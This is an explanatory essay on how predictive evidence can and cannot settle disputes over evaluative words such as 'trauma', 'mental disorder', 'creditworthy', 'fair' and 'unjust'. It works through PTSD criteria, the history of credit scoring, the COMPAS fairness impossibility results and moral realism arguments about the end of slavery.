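*A new perspective on PTSD symptoms after traumatic vs stressful life events* reports that people did not have clearly worse symptoms after events that officially count as traumatic than after other stressful events, such as a serious illness or trouble in a relationship. Among women, 29.9% met the symptom criteria for PTSD after a traumatic event and 28.2% after another stressful event. Among men, the figures were 15.4% and 31.3%. This suggests that the official boundary between the two kinds of event does not follow the risk of illness.

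These percentages don't show that relationship trouble is as dangerous as combat. Most participants came from clinical samples, and people may be more likely to mention a separation to a researcher if it affected them unusually badly, so the risk for everyone who separates could be far lower. Still, the symptoms clearly can follow events outside the definition. *Revisiting the exposure criterion for PTSD* cites several other studies with similar findings, as well as an old review by Naomi Breslau and Glenn Davis, who found no evidence that the psychological effects of extreme events differ in kind from those of other events.

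Exposure to a qualifying event is also a poor predictor of PTSD. *Beyond Criterion A* reports that about two thirds of Americans go through a traumatic event before they are 16, but only 4.7% of American adolescents have ever met the criteria for PTSD. These figures imply a rate of about 7% among those exposed.

Even perfect knowledge of the risks might not determine which events should count as trauma. Suppose 100 people have been assaulted and 900 others have lost a job, and 20% of the first group and 3% of the second develop the same symptoms. Assault is then nearly seven times as dangerous, which seems a good reason to reserve the word "trauma" for it. But 27 of the 47 people with symptoms lost a job, so a definition limited to assault would exclude most of those who need help. Psychiatrists who agreed on every number could still disagree about the definition, because some might want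 it to identify dangerous events and others might want it to include everyone with the symptoms.

The choice matters to patients, because someone whose experience does not qualify can't receive the diagnosis. *PTSD Symptoms After Traumatic Versus Stressful Life Events* warns that such people may miss out on treatment even if their symptoms are just as severe. Some specialists therefore want to abolish the requirement of a qualifying event. Others would keep it or make it stricter, because they think of PTSD as a response to a particular kind of experience and not only as a set of symptoms. No survey of symptoms could refute this view, since by their definition a person who had every symptom after a divorce would have something else.

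The clinical distinction between trauma and other distressing events may not be useful. If people developed the same symptoms after divorce as after assault, recovered at the same rate and benefited from the same therapy, a separate diagnosis would not help anyone predict how patients will fare. The remaining reason for the distinction might be moral, for example that a rape victim deserves a kind of recognition that a divorced person does not.

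### How psychiatrists test a category

Psychiatrists use the same kinds of evidence to test other diagnoses. In 1970 Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed that patients who share a valid diagnosis should have a similar course of illness as well as similar symptoms, and that the illness should run in their families. Psychiatrists later added response to treatment. A diagnosis ought to predict each of these validators, and a doctor can check the predictions later.

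Robins and Guze applied their criteria for diagnostic validity to schizophrenia. Some patients with the diagnosis recovered well, and their relatives had high rates of mood disorders. This suggested that these patients had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia.

Validators also give communities that use a word differently a reason to change their usage. Around 1970, psychiatrists in New York diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than those in London. When a joint research team applied the same criteria to patients in both cities, most of the difference disappeared. Many of the additional patients in New York seemed to have mood disorders, including mania. The diagnosis mattered more once lithium became available, because lithium works well for mania and a misdiagnosed patient might never receive it. American psychiatrists adopted a narrower definition of schizophrenia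 in 1980.

The need to predict therefore constrains "schizophrenia" a good deal, though less precisely than it constrains the name of an infection. Some of the same genes raise the risk of both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, so family evidence does not sharply separate the two. Different validators can also support different groupings of the same patients.

Validators don't settle the more basic question of whether a condition is a disorder at all. Left-handedness runs in families and usually lasts for life. Great musical ability probably does too, and it responds to training. Someone who knew only how well these categories predict could not tell that neither belongs in a manual of mental disorders.

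### The vote on homosexuality

In December 1973, the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association voted to remove homosexuality from the DSM. Opponents forced a referendum in 1974, and 58% of the members who voted supported the decision. Psychiatric diagnosis is only partly a matter of opinion, though people still cite this episode as proof that it is nothing more.

Some of the reasons for diagnosing homosexuality as a mental disorder were predictions that had failed. Many psychiatrists believed that gay men were generally disturbed, but the gay men they had met were mostly patients. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men who were not in therapy. She gave them personality tests and showed the results to experts, who could not tell which men were gay and rated both groups as equally well adjusted.

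Other defenders of the diagnosis did not rely on this prediction. They held that heterosexuality was the normal result of development and that anything else was a failure, however happy and successful the person. Hooker's results were not evidence against that view. Validators could not have settled the matter either, because homosexuality and heterosexuality both have a stable course and rarely respond to attempts to change them.

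The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who drafted the proposal for removal, argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or generally impair a person's ability to function. Under this definition, evidence such as Hooker's could settle whether homosexuality was a disorder, because many gay people were neither distressed nor impaired. But the evidence could not establish that distress and impairment were the right test. Gay activists, who had disrupted the association's meetings since 1970, had pressed psychiatrists to reconsider what the test should be. They also pointed out that much of the distress among gay people came from how others treated them. A 1960 forecast that gay people would be unhappy might have been correct, but it would still have been a poor reason to call them ill.

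### Wakefield's two conditions

Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and psychiatry, made the division explicit in 1992. On Wakefield's analysis, a condition is a disorder only if it meets two requirements:

1. It is a dysfunction, which means that some mechanism in the body or mind fails to do what natural selection designed it to do.
2. It is harmful by the standards of the person's culture.

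The first requirement, dysfunction, is factual. Hearts exist because they pump blood, so a heart that can't pump is dysfunctional whatever anyone thinks of it. The second requirement, harm, is evaluative. Some people are born with the heart on the right side of the chest, which is a failure of normal development, but we don't call it a disorder if it does them no harm. Similarly, a brain fault that makes reading difficult would harm nobody in a society without writing, so it wouldn't be a disorder there.

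Grief is the reverse case, because it is painful but usually involves no dysfunction. Under the 1994 edition of the DSM, clinicians did not normally diagnose major depression in someone who had lost a loved one within the past two months, unless the symptoms were unusually severe. Wakefield and Mark Schmitz tested this exception using later depression as a validator, and found that people whose brief depression had followed a bereavement were hardly more likely to become depressed later than people who had never been depressed. This supported the exception, but the 2013 edition removed it. Opponents of the exception worried that doctors would miss serious depression in bereaved people, some of whom might kill themselves. They may have been right, but their argument depends on how one compares the harm of missing a serious case with the harm of treating ordinary grief as an illness.

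Wakefield's first requirement is harder to test than the example of the heart suggests. Nobody knows exactly what sadness or attention evolved to do, and a mechanism that works as it evolved to can still cause misery in a modern city. A clinician can observe that a patient avoids crowds, but not that a mechanism has failed. In practice, psychiatrists often infer dysfunction from how extreme or disabling the symptoms are, which brings the judgement of harm back into a requirement that was supposed to be factual.

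But the distinction between dysfunction and harm seems sound. Discoveries about the mind could show that a condition thought to be a dysfunction isn't one, or that a condition leads to isolation or early death. For Wakefield, whether a loss is bad enough to count as harm depends on the culture's standards. A psychiatrist who gets those standards wrong can learn of the mistake only from other people, and Wakefield's analysis provides no way to show that the whole culture is wrong.

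Editors of the manual don't seem to have lowered the threshold for disorders in general. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne describe a meta-analysis of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people using successive editions. If the criteria had loosened, more people should have qualified under the later editions. There was no such general trend between 1980 and 2013, although attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and some eating and substance use disorders did expand. "Mental disorder" may have widened more by adding new conditions than by including milder versions of old ones.

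### Why the words widened

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular explanations of why people pay more attention to harm. One is that society is noticing suffering it used to ignore, and the other is that people have become over-sensitive. Both assume that the change has a direction, but drift need not have one.

The corpora contain little evidence that "trauma" has become milder in ordinary writing, even though drift would be easiest to believe for casual speech, where people can call an exam traumatic without consequence. On Reddit, most of the words in Iacob and Uban's list narrowed in meaning. Drift also does not explain why psychiatrists deliberately tightened the list of traumatic events in 2013.

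Better knowledge explains some changes well. Psychiatrists dropped the requirement of fear or horror because it did not help them predict who became ill. Extending "addiction" to gambling may be similar. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, mentions the overlap between some compulsive behaviours and substance addiction as one motive for such extensions. If compulsive gambling has the same course as alcoholism and responds to similar treatment, people who restricted "addiction" to drugs missed a useful similarity.

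It is harder to see what discovery could have shown that bullying need not be intentional. Researchers might have found that children suffer just as much when others exclude them without meaning to. But to conclude that this is bullying, one also has to decide that the victim's suffering matters more than the other children's intentions. That decision changes the moral standard, even if evidence prompted it.

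Differences between individuals also suggest that moral attitudes play a part. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne report that people with a broad concept of bullying tend to have broad concepts of prejudice, trauma and mental disorder too, and are more likely to be politically liberal and empathic. Reading the research on PTSD would give someone no reason to widen "prejudice" as well, so a general sensitivity to harm probably contributes. But these studies compare people at one time, so they can't establish what caused changes over decades.

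Kitsik's examples are better evidence that some of the change is deliberate. Progressives tend to welcome a wider use of "sexual harassment" and of threats to "safety", and to object when people complain too readily of being "cancelled" or "silenced". Some of their opponents do the reverse. If speakers had not noticed that the words' meanings had widened, their reactions would not follow their politics so closely. Kitsik argues that speakers are competing for collective attention. An office that counts an insult as harassment may divert time and money to it from other things.

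"Safety" has widened similarly in artificial intelligence. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the definition used in safety science and argue that people now also apply the word to systemic injustice and human extinction (horizontal creep) and to effects on mental wellbeing (vertical creep). They don't judge whether this is progress. A test could show whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier, but not whether loneliness should be classed as a safety problem or as another kind of problem.

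Some disputes about widening do depend on a different kind of prediction, about what happens when people adopt a broader concept. According to Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, people with a broader concept of mental illness are more willing to seek help. Baes and colleagues cite early evidence that people with a broad concept of trauma may be more prone to post-traumatic reactions. Researchers could test both effects by teaching different definitions to different groups and following them for several years. If the broader definition made people ill without bringing more of them to treatment, most of its supporters would have a strong reason to give it up. If it did both, they would have to decide how much more distress was worth accepting to get more people help.

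## "Creditworthy" and "fair" in statistical scoring

Lenders discover their mistakes more easily than psychiatrists do, because a borrower either repays a loan or doesn't. Over the twentieth century, repayment records gradually replaced opinions about character as the main American test of whether someone was creditworthy. Nothing similar has happened to "fair". Since 2016, researchers have debated many statistical tests of whether a score is fair and have proved that some of the most popular ones conflict, but making better predictions has not settled which test to use.

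### From character to default

In 1841 the Mercantile Agency began selling New York merchants information about people who wanted to buy from them on credit. It later became R.G. Dun & Company, and Harvard Library's *R.G. Dun & Company Credit Reports* describes a 2,522-volume collection of its handwritten reports. The agency recorded how much each firm was worth and, according to the Hagley library's catalogue, the character and reputation of its owners. CEME's *‘Creditworthy’ by Josh Lauer*, a review of a history of credit reporting, explains that creditworthiness was mainly a matter of honesty, and lenders cared more about whether people would pay than whether they could.

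Shops soon wanted the same information about ordinary customers. In *Credit Scoring in the United States*, the sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2019) describes agents who asked around about people's debts, drinking and gambling, and department-store managers who interviewed applicants and noted how they dressed. A manager who turned away a gambler was both condemning gambling and predicting a default. "Creditworthy" was a thick term, and its condemnation or approval was hard to separate from its prediction because lenders thought people failed to pay because of bad character.

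In the 1930s some firms began to award applicants points for their occupation, marital status, race and neighbourhood, and gave credit to anyone whose total was high enough. The designers chose some of these traits because they thought they were signs of moral fibre. A firm could go on awarding points based on a prejudice for years, so using numbers did not by itself expose its beliefs to correction.

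The first statistical test came in 1941, when David Durand, a doctoral student, compared good and bad loans from several dozen banks and finance companies. In theory, a good loan earned enough to cover its costs, including possible losses, but in practice lenders mostly meant that the borrower had repaid without serious trouble. The chapter "How Risks Can Be Studied" in Durand's book gives the example of a New England bank that supplied about 100 loans of each kind. The good borrowers had spent an average of 10.76 years in their current occupation and the bad ones 7.16 years, which supported the lenders' belief that a steady job was a good sign.

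Other beliefs about creditworthiness were less accurate. Durand (1941) reports in *Summary of Findings* that women were better risks than men, which puzzled several credit executives. Retail dealers gave too little weight to the size of the down payment. In most of the samples of cash loans, income had no relation to repayment.

Durand's samples contained no information about character, because useful statistics on it were too difficult to collect, so Durand could not have found that it was irrelevant. Later scoring systems also relied on whatever lenders could easily record. They left character out partly because nobody could measure it, not because it had failed as a predictor.

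Repayment also reveals some lending mistakes more reliably than others. A lender who trusts the wrong person finds out when the payments stop, but a lender who rejects a reliable person usually never finds out. Durand recognised a version of this problem. The samples contained only people lenders had already accepted, so a trait that lenders screened for carefully could look useless in the data. If a bank lends only to people with steady incomes, its records can't show how people without steady incomes would have repaid.

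Lenders were slow to adopt the method. In the late 1950s Fair Isaac, the company that now produces the FICO score, offered to build scoring systems for 50 banks and finance companies, but only one replied. Credit managers did not want to give up judging character, and most loan records were still on paper. By the end of the 1970s, after credit bureaus had computerised their files, lenders used scores in 20 to 30% of credit decisions.

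### What the scores did to the word

Repayment records changed which people lenders called creditworthy, but lenders could not determine from the records where to draw the line. In Durand's New England sample, borrowers with less than ten years in their occupation accounted for 78% of the bad loans and 54.5% of the good ones. A bank that rejected them all would have lost more than half of its good loans. Durand thought the real problem was to find out which of the riskier borrowers were too risky to lend to profitably at the usual rates.

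Suppose a lender gains *g* from a loan that the borrower repays and loses *l* from one that the borrower doesn't. If the chance of default is *q*, lending pays when

(1 − *q*) × *g* > *q* × *l*

or, rearranged, when *q* < *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of $100 and a loss of $900, the lender should accept anyone whose chance of default is below 10%. If the lender raises the interest until the gain is $300, the limit rises to 25% (assuming that the higher payments don't themselves cause more defaults). An applicant with a 20% chance of default has then become creditworthy, though the forecast is the same as before.

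American lenders made this change on a large scale in the late 1980s and 1990s. They had used scores mainly to decide whether to lend, and now used them to set interest rates. Many people whom lenders would once have refused could now borrow at high rates, and a new distinction between "prime" and "subprime" borrowers partly replaced the one between "creditworthy" and "not creditworthy".

From the mid-1990s, lenders increasingly predicted profit as well as default. Kiviat points out that the two can diverge. A customer who always pays on time brings in little interest and no late fees, whereas one who carries a large balance and sometimes misses a payment can be very profitable. Lenders who preferred the second customer wanted to predict a different outcome, not to correct an error in the older scores. They therefore valued different people, much as the fishers and drovers called different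 river levels good. Kiviat concludes that risk scoring has separated creditworthiness from any stable meaning. This goes a little too far, since lenders who want to predict default over the same period still have good reason to agree about most applicants, although the need to predict doesn't determine which outcome a lender should choose.

Outcomes could still show that the scores were wrong, sometimes with severe consequences. In the early 2000s, investors who bought shares in pools of mortgages relied partly on credit scores to judge the loans' risk. The scores did not accurately predict how the loans would perform, and they contributed to the housing finance crisis that followed.

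"Creditworthy" has kept some of its moral content. Lauer (2008) argues in *The good consumer* that a person's financial identity is a form of moral identity, and how people use scores today offers some evidence for this. Kiviat cites a study in which loan officers looked for the story behind a low score and thought polite, punctual applicants less risky. Executives at scoring companies have suggested that people with poor grades take their obligations less seriously. People even ask about credit scores on dates. But treating a low score as a sign of bad character is a further judgement, which the score's success at predicting default doesn't support. Someone may default because of illness, or because a lender sold them a loan they could never have repaid.

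### Predictors that lenders may not use

In the early 1970s one American scoring system gave applicants 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and none for being black. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its later amendments forbade lenders to consider race, sex, marital status and national origin. Congress banned the use of these traits for reasons other than a failure to predict repayment. Durand's samples suggested that women were more likely than men to repay, though many lenders still required a husband's permission before lending to a married woman.

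The ban can therefore make a score less accurate. Suppose that, among equal numbers of women and men with otherwise identical records, 4% of the women and 8% of the men default. A score that ignores sex gives all of them a 6% risk, which is too high for the women and too low for the men. A lender could demonstrate this error without showing that the ban was a mistake, because the ban's supporters are making a claim about how to treat borrowers, namely that people should not pay more for a loan because of their sex.

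Regulators nevertheless encouraged statistical scoring. When the Federal Reserve put the law into effect, it distinguished "statistically sound" methods from all others, and lenders adopted scores partly to protect themselves against accusations of discrimination. Marron's *‘Lending by numbers’* describes how the state approved of scoring to promote equality, while lenders used it to control defaults.

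Removing race from the form did not remove its influence, because lenders could still use postcodes and other information correlated with race. In 2007, 52% of black Americans and 30% of Hispanic Americans had credit scores in the lowest fifth, compared with 16% of white Americans. These figures alone can't show whether the scores are unfair, because that depends on what fairness requires of a score. A dispute about criminal courts made this problem famous.

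### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. It scores each defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire that does not ask about race. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what the defendants did over the next two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted anyone with a score of 5 or more as "higher risk", and anyone arrested for a new offence as having reoffended.

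| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled "higher risk". Northpointe replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups and pointed to figures like those in the last row, which show that black and white defendants labeled "higher risk" were about equally likely to reoffend. ProPublica answered that the score might serve judges well but looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classed as future criminals.

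Both sides could say that fairness means treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that this principle does not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which cases are alike. ProPublica compared people who went on to behave the same way, while Northpointe compared people who had received the same label.

### Why the two definitions conflict

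Within months, several researchers proved that no one could have satisfied both sides by building a better-balanced tool. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used four quantities, each measured separately within a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend.
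- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend. The tool catches a fraction 1 − FNR of them, so it makes *pN*(1 − FNR) correct high-risk predictions. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people don't reoffend, and it wrongly labels (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR of them high risk. Among everyone with the high-risk label, a share PPV is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for each correct one. This means that

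(1 − *p*)*N* × FPR = *pN*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ (unless the tool never wrongly labels anyone high risk). For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool labels 300 of them high risk. Since 60% of its high-risk labels are correct, it must also label 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders high risk, so the false positive rate is 0.40. In the second group, it labels 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders high risk, so the false positive rate is about 0.17.

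One could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 in two ways, and each has a drawback. If the label stays equally reliable for both groups, the tool must miss about 74% of the first group's reoffenders, compared with 40% of the second's. If the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, "high risk" will mean a 78% chance of reoffending in the first group and 60% in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take the label more seriously for the first group.

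Putting the exact counts from Broward County into the formula reproduces the false positive rates of 45% and 23% in ProPublica's results. But the difference in base rates explains only part of that gap. With equal PPV and FNR, it would have made black defendants' false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also rated a larger share of the black reoffenders high risk.

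Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, for example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 reoffend. The two balance conditions require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too.

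The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of reoffenders and *x* that of non-reoffenders, and suppose that both are the same in each group. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

*py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*

which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If *y* is less than 1, then *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so they must have the same base rate. If *y* equals 1, *x* must be 0, and the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues show that approximate versions of the conditions bring a similar restriction, and that it applies to human judges as much as to software.

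### What better data can and can't do

A more accurate tool would make fewer mistakes about both groups. If PPV rose to 0.9 and FNR fell to 0.1 in the example, the false positive rates would fall from 0.40 and 0.17 to 0.10 and about 0.04. Everyone should welcome this, whichever definition they prefer. But the first group's rate would still be 7/3 of the second's, because the ratio depends only on the base rates and stays the same until the errors disappear.

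Better data can also correct the figures that the two sides argue about. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had made a data-processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in the sample. Correcting it reduced the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changed the predictive values, but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the false negative rate only among reoffenders, so including too many reoffenders need not change either rate. ProPublica and Northpointe could both accept this correction without changing their minds about which of these measures matters.

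The data record arrests rather than reoffending itself, and Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the gap between the true base rates may be smaller or larger than the recorded gap. The error signal for COMPAS therefore depends partly on policing. If the true rates turned out to be equal, the proofs would no longer rule out satisfying both definitions, but as long as they differ, someone still has to choose between the two.

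The choice depends partly on what a court does with the score. Suppose that everyone labelled high risk receives 12 months in prison and everyone else receives 2. Chouldechova shows that the gap between two groups' average sentences for non-reoffenders then equals the difference in sentence length multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Here that is 10 × (0.40 − 0.17), or about 2.3 months. If the court instead offered high-risk people help with housing and work, the same errors would give the first group extra help. So identical forecasts, with the same false positive rates, might wrong people in one court and benefit them in another.

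As with the ethics board, prediction can't establish how bad each kind of mistake is. Chouldechova cites estimates that wrongly labelling a dangerous person low risk is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as the opposite error. Researchers can measure some of what goes into these estimates, such as the harm that released defendants do, but they can't measure how bad a robbery is compared with a month of needless imprisonment.

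Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a particular definition of fairness. A poll could show which definition most people would call fair, but it would only show how people use the word, and the majority might change their minds after hearing the arguments.

### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) considers eleven statistical criteria that people have proposed as necessary for fairness, and argues that at most one of them is. Hedden uses a thought experiment, describing a prediction procedure that is obviously fair and checking which criteria it violates.

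Each person receives a coin at random, and each coin has a label that correctly states its chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms. The procedure predicts heads for each person whose label states a chance above a half. It doesn't take the rooms into account, and nobody could make better predictions. In Room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In Room B, 10 people have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

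| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The procedure makes twice as many mistakes about Room B because the coins there are closer to even. It violates ten of the eleven criteria, even though the rooms have the same base rate. But it treats no one unfairly because of their room, so Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, which leaves only calibration within groups as a possible requirement. This result counts against ProPublica's inference from unequal error rates, but it gives Northpointe little support, since equal positive predictive value and equal overall accuracy are among the ten.

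Hedden gives a separate reason for keeping calibration. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% risk for one group and a 50% risk for another, giving people in both groups that score would seem to amount to treating them differently because of their group. However, calibration might not be enough for fairness, and Hedden allows that violating one of the other criteria can be evidence of unfairness. If a court used a fair prediction unfairly, Hedden would often keep the prediction and change the decision rule, or the social conditions behind the different base rates.

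Calibration conflicts with the idea behind the credit laws. The lender who gave men and women the same 6% risk ignored their sex, as the law requires, and so produced a score that was calibrated for neither. Hedden discusses a similar case in which coins have no labels but everyone knows that those in one room are more likely to land heads. If a fair score can't both be calibrated and ignore the rooms, Hedden is inclined to give up the requirement to ignore them. Someone who thinks that a loan should not cost more because of the borrower's sex might well give up calibration instead.

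In ProPublica's data, women whom COMPAS labelled high risk reoffended at a rate of 47.5% over two years, compared with 61.2% for men, which suggests that the score overstated women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. By Hedden's criterion, women may have had a stronger fairness complaint against the county than black defendants did, although COMPAS became famous for the debate about race.

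### What philosophical argument can correct

Hedden's example works as a kind of error signal. Anyone who thinks that fairness requires equal false positive rates but agrees that the coin-reader is perfectly fair has contradicted themselves and must give up one of those views. Similar arguments have had some success. Few researchers now think that a fair predictor must label the same share of each group high risk, because a predictor that was right about everyone would break this rule whenever the base rates differed.

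But an argument by example corrects only those who accept the verdict on the example and think it carries over to the case in dispute. Many of Hedden's critics deny that it carries over. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply that different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. The label on a coin states the chance for that particular coin, whereas a defendant's score depends on how other people with similar records behaved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several related objections. Lazar and Stone argue that if a model works badly for a disadvantaged group because of past injustice, those who rely on it may reinforce that injustice. Grant points out that poor people who would repay a loan have trouble proving it, because they share so many traits with people who would not; there is no comparable problem in Room B.

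These objections seem strong against using the coin example to clear COMPAS, but Hedden doesn't try to do that. They are weaker against the claim that fairness alone never requires equal error rates. To defend that requirement, critics need to explain which features of real groups make it apply, and several have begun to do so.

The debate was still going in 2025, when Babic and Johnson King argued that fairness requires decision-makers to care equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as evidence that decision-makers don't. In the coin example, the ratio of the two rates is 3 in Room A and 1 in Room B, but anyone who knows how the procedure works can see that it favours neither room. This does not refute their view, because evidence can be misleading.

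Others doubt that the criteria capture fairness at all. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. This fits the COMPAS dispute fairly well. A judge wants to know how much to trust the label, which positive predictive value measures, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares more about the false positive rate. If the two definitions of "fair" serve different people's needs, accurate forecasts will not reconcile them.

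Also in 2025, Hu challenged calibration, the one criterion that Hedden had kept. A score that is calibrated for black and white defendants may not be calibrated for men and women, and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group. Someone who requires calibration therefore has to say which groups matter. Most people would include racial groups but not people born on a Tuesday. They could cite the history of slavery and segregation, but they could not work out from a defendant's chance of reoffending whether that history was a good reason.

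## "Unjust" as an explanation of why slavery ended

Some philosophers argue that a society that treats some of its members unjustly will have trouble sooner or later, and that this is part of the reason slavery ended. If they are right, an evaluative word like "unjust" can help us make long-range predictions.

### The proton and the burning cat

The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the best-known reason for doubting this in *Ethics and observation* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and immediately judges that a proton has gone by. The best explanation of this judgement includes the proton, which caused the trail. If the physicist's training explained the judgement equally well without a proton, the judgement would not be evidence of one.

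Suppose that someone turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat, and immediately judges that this is wrong. To explain the judgement, we need the children, the cat, the petrol and the onlooker's moral upbringing, but we don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really is wrong. Harman accepts that a moral principle may explain why the act is wrong, but the wrongness doesn't seem to affect what the onlooker sees or thinks. Harman also argues that even if the children burned the cat because it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did.

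### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman with a test, which a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining some fact, the fact would still have held if the assumption had been false. To apply the test, we ask whether the onlooker would still have condemned the children if they had not been doing wrong. We have to imagine them doing something else, because two acts can't differ only in wrongness (philosophers say that moral facts "supervene" on the other facts). If the children had been stroking the cat, the onlooker would not have condemned them, so the wrongness seems relevant to explaining the condemnation.

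Sturgeon applied the same reasoning to slavery. Slavery is ancient, but widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, according to *Reply to Harman* (2022), a set of Pomona College course notes.

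This explanation has the merit of predicting that opposition should grow fastest where slavery is worst. But the prediction fits the history badly. In much of Brazil and the Caribbean, more enslaved people died than were born, while in the United States their numbers grew through births. Slavery in Brazil was deadlier by this measure, yet Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish it. Sturgeon's defenders could reply that American slavery was worse in other ways, for example because owners rarely freed anyone. But they would need to say which ways count before looking at where opposition arose.

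Harman may instead have been asking whether the onlooker would still have condemned the children if they had burned the cat exactly as they did, but this had not been wrong. Sturgeon grants that the onlooker would have. He replies that a physicist with a badly mistaken theory would also "see" protons that weren't there, so in this respect ethics is no worse off than physics. That is true of a single observation, but over time the physicist's theory will probably lead to failed predictions about other experiments. Sturgeon's reply does not identify anything that would expose a mistaken moral theory in the same way.

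### Discontent as feedback

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) offers a mechanism that might expose such mistakes, starting with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist, can drink either milk or water (the blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) retells the example). Milk will make him feel worse and water better, whatever he believes, and he can learn this by trying them. "Good for Lonnie" therefore has an error signal that doesn't depend on other speakers.

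Railton extends this idea to whole societies. He holds that what is morally right is what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. When a society neglects some members' interests, they become discontented, discover that others share their grievance, and join together to press for change. Their pressure tends to move social norms closer to what is right.

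Railton compares this explanation to saying that a roof fell in because the rafters were thinner than they ought to have been for a house that gets so much snow. "Ought" is informative here because it refers to what is needed to hold up the roof. "Unjust" might be informative in the same way, if a society needs justice to keep its members' cooperation.

The comparison also suggests a weakness, because a government may be able to survive by satisfying only the people who could overthrow it. Discontent would then push it towards a bargain in which the strong count for more than the weak, which could be very different from counting everyone's interests equally.

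### Cohen's argument about slavery

The philosopher Joshua Cohen makes the most detailed case that slavery's injustice helped to end it, in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997). His argument has four steps.

1. Slavery conflicted with the basic interests of slaves in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
2. This conflict made slavery unjust, because slaves could not have accepted it in a free, reasonable and informed agreement.
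3. The same conflict made slavery harder to sustain.
4. Calling slavery unjust conveys something relevant to its end that we don't convey by saying only that it conflicted with slaves' interests.

The evidence for the first step is that slaves ran away, worked slowly, bought their freedom when they could, and sometimes revolted, which contradicts their owners' claims that they were content. The second step relies on the idea, familiar from the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, that just arrangements are those people could agree to on fair terms.

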